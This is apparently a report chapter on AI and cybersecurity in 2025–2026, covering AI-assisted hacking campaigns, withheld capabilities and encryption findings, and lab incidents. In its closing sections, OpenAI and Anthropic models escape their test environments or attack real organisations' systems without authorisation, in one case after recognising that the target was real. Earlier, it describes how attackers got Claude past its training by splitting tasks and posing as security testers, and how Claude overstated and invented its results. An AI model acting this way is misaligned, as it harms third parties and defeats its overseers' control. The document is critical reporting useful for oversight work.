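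A foothold that was already five years old in early 2024 was in place more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so holding back AI models would not have prevented it. But this kind of hacking takes a lot of skilled labour, since people have to study each network and type the commands. AI could reduce that labour or let people with less skill attempt it.

### The espionage campaign run with Claude

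In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which, it said, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

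The operators chose the targets and connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary hacking tools. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms testing a client's defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to breaking in.

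Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If people did only the remaining 10 to 20 per cent, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Even with ten minutes of review for each hour of Claude's work, one person could supervise six such attacks at once.

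The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic didn't say how long that took.

Several security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that other defenders can search for, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that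 experts also disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been.

Outsiders can't check the 80 to 90 per cent figure, and it measures the amount of work rather than its importance. Choosing a target, for example, takes little time but matters a great deal. Still, the report would be odd as marketing, since Anthropic admitted that a simple lie had got past Claude's training and that Claude had invented results.

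### What attackers did with Claude in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, makes the earlier account more believable, although the evidence still comes from the same company. The report describes similar methods in several unconnected operations, and this time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for some of them.

| Operators | Targets | What Anthropic observed |
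|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Theft of diplomatic and military email and of a drone maker's software |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations in several countries | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Associates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Full control of one victim's cloud systems about three hours after using a single stolen login token |
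| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, many of them political | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 |

Anthropic thinks the Russian operators match Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds operation. Normally, once security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, its makers have to write a new version. These operators had AI agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products couldn't detect it. Defenders who rely on recognising known malware may therefore gain much less time from each discovery.

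The Chinese-speaking group is the most relevant to infrastructure because it looked for flaws in network appliances, the kind of device Volt Typhoon uses to break in. Anthropic called the group's findings only possible zero-days, although the group had tested a major security product in its own laboratory and confirmed several unknown flaws. RAND's experts had thought that only states were likely to have a stock of zero-days. If even half of the group's findings were real, a small team with an AI model could start to build such a stock.

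None of the cases involved a power cut or anything like it. The closest was a claim by the ShinyHunters associates that they could remotely control the current in an energy company's car chargers in customers' homes. They had a reason to exaggerate, because they were trying to extort money.

The attacks also depended on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and devices that nobody had updated. AI mainly reduced the labour needed, and people still chose the targets. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. We can't tell from the report how common such attacks are, because Anthropic selected the most notable cases and can see only what people do with Claude.

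That last limit matters especially for states that want to stay hidden. Anthropic, an American company, can see the requests a government sends to Claude, and it used them to identify both the Chinese and the Russian operations. A group hoping to stay inside a water company for five years would be better off running a model on its own computers, even if that model were somewhat weaker.

### The open letter of August 2026

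On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes this window as a matter of months. The signatories expected attacks to become far more widespread as models around the world improved, but thought defenders could use the same AI abilities to fix old weaknesses first.

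OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to treat the problem as urgently as a serious incident and fix its own most dangerous weaknesses. It asks operators that can't update a system without interrupting an essential service to add other protections and check that they work. The signatories want security companies to give infrastructure operators hands-on help, and governments to pay for defence where hospitals, water utilities and local authorities cannot. They ask AI developers to provide "significant funding", training and access to capable models.

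Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones. Such organisations are unlikely to fix their systems without outside money and staff.

The letter calls for early investment, but it contains no sums, deadlines or binding rules, so nobody will be able to tell later whether a signatory did what it promised. It also doesn't ask any developer to delay or withhold a model. The closest it comes is a request for "responsible model access", and it says the worldwide advance of hacking abilities can be a net positive.

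The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen criticized the omission of rules. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch, the group's director of federal AI policy, argued that a threat serious enough to require urgent government action also calls for binding rules and independent oversight of the companies creating it. Branch accused the companies of lobbying against such rules and oversight.

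The signatories could reasonably argue against relying on a delay, because rules for American developers won't stop models elsewhere from improving. But that doesn't justify leaving out dates and amounts for their own contributions. Several of them sell the AI and security products that the letter recommends, so it isn't surprising that they prefer more use of AI.

### Data centres as military targets

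An enemy can also physically attack the computers that AI runs on. On 1 March 2026, early in the US and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 Amazon services were disrupted. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre specialist, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

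Cloud companies spread their computers across separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. Amazon's UAE region had three zones, and the strikes disabled two of them. Separate zones protect well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but an attacker can target more than one.

Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on 21 July and said it did so because Amazon provided cloud services to US military intelligence. Iran described a cruise-missile attack, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Satellite images of extensive damage, mentioned in CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), support part of Iran's account. CNN counted at least five data centres in the region that Iran or the United States had attacked, including one in Iran. Amazon's sites in both Gulf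 countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

The Amazon sites were general cloud facilities, used for banking and food delivery as well as AI. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military ran an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, and that the military did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its work.

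A more obvious AI target is Stargate UAE, a huge computing cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. Iran's armed forces threatened it in an April video that included a map of the site. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the wider campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The UAE will probably spread the data centres across the country, and is considering putting some underground and adding air defences. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned.

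Spreading a campus across several sites makes it harder to destroy but could make model weights easier to steal, since a developer that runs its best model at ten sites has ten copies to guard. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping its newest weights at the best-protected sites and running older models at the others.

### Whether delaying the newest models would have helped

Anthropic found that the attackers in its 2026 hacking cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, so delaying those two would not have prevented any of the attacks it described.

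This could mean that the restrictions on Fable and Mythos worked. Attackers did want Anthropic's newest models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, looking for a way to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. But attackers had had little time to misuse Fable 5, which had been on sale only since June, and perhaps they also found the older models good enough. Contractors did get into Mythos Preview without permission, though Anthropic didn't class their use as malicious hacking.

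Delaying the release of the models these attackers used might have done more. The gain would have depended on how soon open models caught up, because attackers have to wait only until the developer releases an ability or an open model matches it, whichever comes first. If open models are six months behind, a year's delay gains six months. Anthropic's data doesn't include attackers who use open models, so we can't tell from its report how many there are.

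Anthropic says it keeps developing and releasing such models because defenders need the same abilities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence from the 2025 campaign. Defenders' needs are a good reason to give them capable models, but a weaker reason to sell those models to everybody at the same time, since a developer can let defenders use a model first.

The time gained helps only if defenders use it. In one confirmed case, Volt Typhoon probably got in through a known flaw in a firewall that the owner had not updated, and it hid its traffic by sending it through old routers that their makers no longer supported. A few more months would help a small water company if someone paid for new equipment and the staff to install it. The extra time would do little against hackers who already had the company's administrator password, unless the company also searched its network and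 removed them.

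## Claude Mythos and the encryption discoveries: capabilities held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, from the public to give others time to repair their systems. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they were also withholding research findings, because their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

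### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Everyone else had to wait, although a few contractors gained access to it without permission that spring.

Hacking ability includes at least two skills. The first is finding a flaw, such as noticing that a program mishandles a file of unexpected length, and this is mostly what defenders need. Attackers must also be able to exploit the flaw, for instance by building a file that gives them control of the computer when the program mishandles it.

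Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend set by earlier models. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the model, because the model's main advance was in turning flaws into attacks. Its benefit to defenders is less certain, since they might have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale. A working attack is still useful to defenders, because it proves that a flaw is dangerous and helps them decide what to repair first.

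On 9 June, about two months after the restricted launch, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic evidently didn't wait for defenders to finish their repairs, because most of the flaws it had reported were still not marked as fixed in November. It seems to have relied on the safeguards instead.

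### What the delay bought

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it critically in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine described the review in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws. Even if they made all 217 fixes in the seven months after April, or 31 a month, the rest would take another 13 years at that rate.

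The situation is probably somewhat better than it appears from the ledger, because a maintainer may repair a flaw without anyone updating it, and the remaining flaws may be less serious than those already fixed. Still, neither two months nor the time from April to November was long enough for most of the repairs.

If other developers kept to the trend, they could have been expected to match Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation by about November, seven months after April. Anthropic waited only two of those seven months before releasing Fable 5. The safeguards then held back the riskiest uses, apparently with some success, but they could do so only until somebody else sold the same ability without them.

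Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

If the share stays steady at 1.4 per cent, 100,000 recorded flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers exploit, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. These figures are rough because attackers may start exploiting a flaw long after someone records it. Finding so many flaws isn't in itself bad news, since most of them existed before anyone recorded them. But defenders have more repairs to install and cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

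Fixing a flaw can also help attackers. They can compare the program before and after the update to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update yet. A model that is good at exploiting flaws speeds this up, so a programme like Glasswing fully protects people only once they have installed the updates.

Large companies can cope with this much better than small ones. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, exceeding its total for any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft has thousands of engineers and sends updates to its customers automatically. A widely used free program may have two or three volunteers, who now receive reports faster than they can read them.

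Critics complain that restricted access favours large firms. A selected company can secure its products before its competitors can, and learn early how to use a powerful model. The usual defence is that software from the largest suppliers runs almost everywhere, so repairing it first protects the most people. This justifies including those suppliers, but not excluding hospitals, water companies or the security firms that serve them.

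Critics have also called the restriction marketing. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and Anthropic did sell a similar model two months later. Epoch AI's review supports the charge only in part. The model's ability to exploit flaws did jump, so Anthropic wasn't inventing the danger, but the gain in finding flaws was uncertain, which suggests that some of the excitement was excessive. Anthropic may have wanted both to warn people and to gain publicity.

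### The encryption warnings

A flaw in an encryption method affects every program that uses it, and the only lasting repair is to replace the method, whereas a software flaw affects one program and the program's maker can usually fix it with an update.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two must agree on a secret key over a connection that a stranger may be recording. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. Each side publishes one number and keeps a related number secret, and working out the secret number from the published one would take impossibly long. The two common methods are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and the newer elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a hard problem about points on a curve. Both can also produce digital signatures, which prove, for example, that a software update came from its maker.

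A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. No such machine exists yet, but since 2024 the US standards agency NIST has been publishing post-quantum standards to replace the methods that rely on these problems. The main ones are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

The public learned of the AI discoveries in stages. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on two of the new lattice standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack harmless in practice, because it needs far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical.

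Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a more serious warning, telling the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. In a press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the agency said AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some current encryption. But in a statement the same day with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA said recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption.

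Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice that day. Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) urges organisations to adopt NIST's new standards as soon as possible and doesn't mention the discoveries. Several of the eight companies run much of the internet's infrastructure, so their support should speed up adoption, whatever their reasons.

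Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their involvement on Saturday 5 December. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They also said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice research.

By then the mixed messages had done some damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes Bitcoin plunging and shares in security companies soaring as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. A US official felt the need to tell people they didn't have to hoard food.

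There is fairly good evidence that the discovery is real. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid. The centre learned of the discovery from the NSA, so it is not an entirely separate source, but it has its own specialists and no AI model to sell.

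### What remains secret

Neither the companies nor the US government has said which methods are affected, how the attacks work or how much computing power they need. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that academic cryptographers have been largely silent and that, as he understands it, those who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

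Several clues point to elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list of methods in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

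RSA may be at less risk. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the discoveries did not break the version of RSA used in online finance. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance suggests a larger version, 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. The agency would be unlikely to recommend this if it expected RSA to fail soon.

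The guidance is weaker evidence about elliptic curves than it looks. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the listed methods has government approval for national security systems, so the NSA might have told operators to remove them anyway. Schneier's source therefore matters more than Valsorda's inference, although the source is anonymous, so only Schneier can question them.

Cryptographers call a method broken when any attack works substantially faster than it should, so a thief may be unable to use an attack that breaks P-256. A public key on this curve is a point Q = dG, where G is a fixed, publicly known point and d is the owner's secret number. A computer can calculate Q from d in a fraction of a second, but the best published way to recover d from Q takes about 2^128 steps.

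Suppose an attacker can carry out a billion billion steps a second, which is generous.

| Steps needed to find one secret key | Time at a billion billion steps a second |
|---|---|
| 2^128 (the best published attack) | About 10 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About two weeks |

Cryptographers would call the curve broken in either of the last two cases, but only the attack that takes 2^80 steps would be useful to a spy, so Schneier's source and the government could both be right. The table also shows that the danger could grow quickly, since a few improvements might make an impractical attack practical. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect attacks to improve.

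Keeping the details secret does less harm here than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because a bank can replace its encryption without knowing what is wrong with the old method, while a programmer has to find a mistake to fix it. But the bank may have hundreds of systems, and without the details it can't easily tell which to change first. NIST did little to help. Its statement of 3 December named no algorithms, and Soghoian noticed that neither NIST's home page nor its news pages linked to the statement.

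### Data recorded today and the time needed to replace encryption

The agencies want organisations to hurry even though nobody is known to be using the attacks, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting such messages.

A simple inequality describes who should worry. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years until its owner replaces the encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old method. Some of the data will be exposed if

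x + y > z

Suppose a hospital sends medical records that should stay private for 20 years, and will replace its encryption in four years. The last records sent under the old method are safe only if nobody can break it for 24 years. Before December, most people estimated how long such encryption would last by guessing when someone would build a large quantum computer. An attack that runs on ordinary computers could make that time much shorter.

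The hospital cannot later protect data that an eavesdropper has already stored. Changing the encryption reduces y, which limits how much more data is exposed. The time an attack takes still matters, because modern systems normally create a new key for each connection. If each key took a separate two-week attack, a spy with one such installation could decrypt about 26 connections a year and would target diplomats rather than online shoppers.

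Replacing signatures is less urgent in one respect. An attacker can't fake a signed software update until they can forge signatures, so recording old signatures gains them little. This may be why the US government set an earlier deadline for replacing the methods used to agree on keys than for replacing signatures.

An executive order in June set the federal deadlines, as Matishak and Martin report. Google had already brought its recommended date forward by a year in March, according to Sabin. Anthropic and OpenAI have now brought their plans forward by several years.

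| Systems | Deadline for post-quantum encryption |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google's recommendation | 2029 |
| Most important US federal systems, for agreeing on keys | 2030 |
| Most important US federal systems, for signatures | 2031 |
| All US federal agencies | 2035 |

These dates may soon change. On 27 October, NIST published a final timetable under which its standards would disallow quantum-vulnerable cryptography after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Just over five weeks later, NIST said it would soon issue a more aggressive timetable.

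Replacing encryption takes years because it is built into so many things. An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including in software bought from others. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can rely on it. Some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life, so the owner has to replace the device. The NSA warned that organisations may face costly replacements later if they keep buying such equipment without the new protection.

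Soghoian warns that rushing the change could take important systems down. He compares it to the Y2K work, when companies had to correct software that stored years as two digits, except that this time they may not have years to plan and test. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the change a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. That seems sensible given what is publicly known, since a botched upgrade that shuts down a hospital's computers for a day does real harm, while the attack may still be impractical.

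The new methods may also have weaknesses. The NSA's advice surprised Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new, and cryptographers trust a method mainly because many people have failed to break it over many years. Anthropic said its lattice research had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices that the new standards use. An organisation can reduce this risk by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. It can also build systems that make it easy to swap one method for another, which the NSA calls cryptographic agility. This costs more at first but would help again if a model found a weakness in the replacements.

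### A secret only as safe as its holders

Anthropic's work to guard Mythos Preview was largely separate from other organisations' work to repair their software. The encryption findings link the developers' security to everyone else's, because until the world has replaced the old encryption methods, its protection depends partly on nobody stealing the findings from Anthropic, OpenAI or the governments they have told.

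A mathematical attack may fit on a few pages, so it is as hard to guard as any other research idea, and a foreign intelligence service now has a strong reason to look for the findings. Neither company appears to be secure against states, and in October Cathedral's agents reached internal messages and meeting transcripts at Anthropic. Nobody has said that these included anything about encryption, and Anthropic may have kept the findings somewhere much safer.

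The models that made the discoveries also need protection, since someone who stole one might be able to use it to find the weaknesses again. The public clues would make this easier by suggesting where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were strengthening safeguards on the models they sell and use internally, to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

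Even perfect security at both companies wouldn't keep the secret indefinitely. Two research teams found the weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do the same once it had an equally capable model. The companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the secret getting out by theft, leak or rediscovery is 30 per cent a year. It would then have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting until the middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own encryption. Its chance of lasting would fall to 24 per cent (0.7^4) by the end of 2030 and 4 per cent by the end of 2035. Better security at the developers would improve these odds, but it can't remove the risk of rediscovery. So the companies' secrecy most helps organisations that change their encryption in the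 next year or two.

The NSA is considering a rule that people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work must hold government security clearances, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The agency would also get the first look at any significant findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* also mentions possible limits on commercial customers, to make it harder for them to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

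Clearances would probably reduce the risk from insiders, although they would exclude many foreign researchers. Giving the NSA the first look is harder to accept, because its job includes breaking other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. It would learn of each weakness before the public and might prefer to use it for a while. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the present weaknesses and kept quiet. There is no public evidence that it did, but he is right that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in such decisions, since a late repair leaves everyone else vulnerable for longer.

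The three largest American developers have already stopped some of this research at the NSA's request. Faisal reports that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, that Google's nearly stopped in November, and that news of OpenAI's pause appeared on 30 November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. The developers have paused only this use of AI and are still building more capable models.

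In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research, saying they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) includes the same objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

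The objection is strong against a permanent ban, because defenders would eventually learn of new weaknesses from attackers, but it is weaker against a short pause. Organisations already have years of work to do on the weaknesses that the companies have reported. Another discovery in the same old methods would add a secret to guard, and the advice would still be to replace those methods. Research on the post-quantum standards is different because a serious weakness there would change the advice, and it would be far easier to deal with if found before the whole world has switched.

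## OpenAI's halt to training work after its models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping part of its training work. The halt affected the models OpenAI was preparing to sell, while the NSA's later requests to AI developers paused only one line of research.

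### The missed warnings

The models first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. Its investigators found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company made its role public on 21 July.

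The breaches had started weeks earlier, on 26 May, when one of the models exploited a flaw in OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI researchers disclosed this in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. After the models caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that they had compromised the system. The company repaired it by 6 July and resumed work, but two days later the models had found another way out.

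OpenAI could have stopped in early July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it treated the problem as a fault to repair. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May. The managers who dealt with the July outage didn't grasp how serious this was. OpenAI also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It already had similar monitoring on many training runs, but not on these tests.

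### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

The model mainly responsible was easy to give up because it was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. It was about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. Four days later it found another version from the same family still running, which it had missed when it first decided what to shut down.

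Stopping work on the models OpenAI meant to sell was more expensive. Most of that work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the terms of the halt.

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Stopped them immediately after the incident | Case by case, under new controls |
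| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks | By 18 August, though many Astra jobs were still waiting |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Put it on hold | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and work on its products during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

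The break-in was not the only reason for the halt. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. It later concluded that Astra had. Astra took no part in the break-in, but its abilities would have been a reason for stricter controls anyway, and we can't tell how long the halt would have lasted because of the break-in alone.

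OpenAI set several conditions for resuming work. Model-written code must run in a more strongly isolated environment, and no single breach should let a model reach the internet or OpenAI's other networks. Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended, but didn't say how much would be enough.

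OpenAI also tightened access to model weights and closed many routes by which data could leave its research computers. Two years earlier, RAND had recommended similar measures to prevent theft. The halt may therefore have made the weights safer from spies as well, though probably not safe from a determined state.

### What the halt cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card. None of OpenAI's posts about the halt gives an original release date, so outsiders can't tell how late the release was.

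A rough calculation suggests that the pause itself set OpenAI back only slightly. RAND estimates that effective computing grows fifteenfold a year. At that rate, even two weeks without any progress would forgo growth of about 11 per cent (15^(14/365) ≈ 1.11), and OpenAI stopped only some of its work.

The new monitoring could set OpenAI back more than the halt in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. On a fixed computing budget, monitoring would take up about a sixth of the total, equivalent to losing two months of running those models every year.

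The halt also benefited the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior safety staff had already left. Freedman also doubted that either OpenAI or Anthropic could be counted on to take enough time, given market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's behaviour from the inside.

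### The escape in September

The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and again paused the training of its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). A senior member of its safety staff said that this time the company had also temporarily stopped all use of its most capable models. OpenAI promised not to resume training until it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts to break its own defences.

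The September escape, which involved sending a few questions to a chatbot, was far less serious than July's break-in at another company, and OpenAI reported it sooner, within a week. But the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI model may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend, and OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about it.

The second pause is in some ways more encouraging than the first, because OpenAI stopped after a much smaller incident. It also shows that OpenAI had overestimated its repairs in August. A company that decides for itself when it is safe to restart has a strong commercial reason to restart early, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

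### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reported these on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything.

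These models didn't have to escape their test environment, which was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security-testing company that supplied it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that it blamed the test set-up more than the models' behaviour.

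Anthropic soon had to qualify this. One of the three models, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a separate test where it was meant to have internet access. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the models' behaviour as well as the company's own security. In a later assessment, Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, and the model still attacked. The company added that the models had never strayed from their assigned exercise or tried to hide what they did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much wider search found only one more incident.

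The August post also revealed that Anthropic had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to Axios, the company had said in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic paused some kinds of training rather than whole models, but few readers of the mid-August statement would have guessed that there was any pause.

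In April, before anyone knew of these incidents, Anthropic took a more impressive step. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It worried that Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers and that its defences had not kept up with its own use of AI agents. This shows that a developer can put security ahead of other work without waiting for a disaster, but the effort overlooked the outside test environments where the incidents happened.

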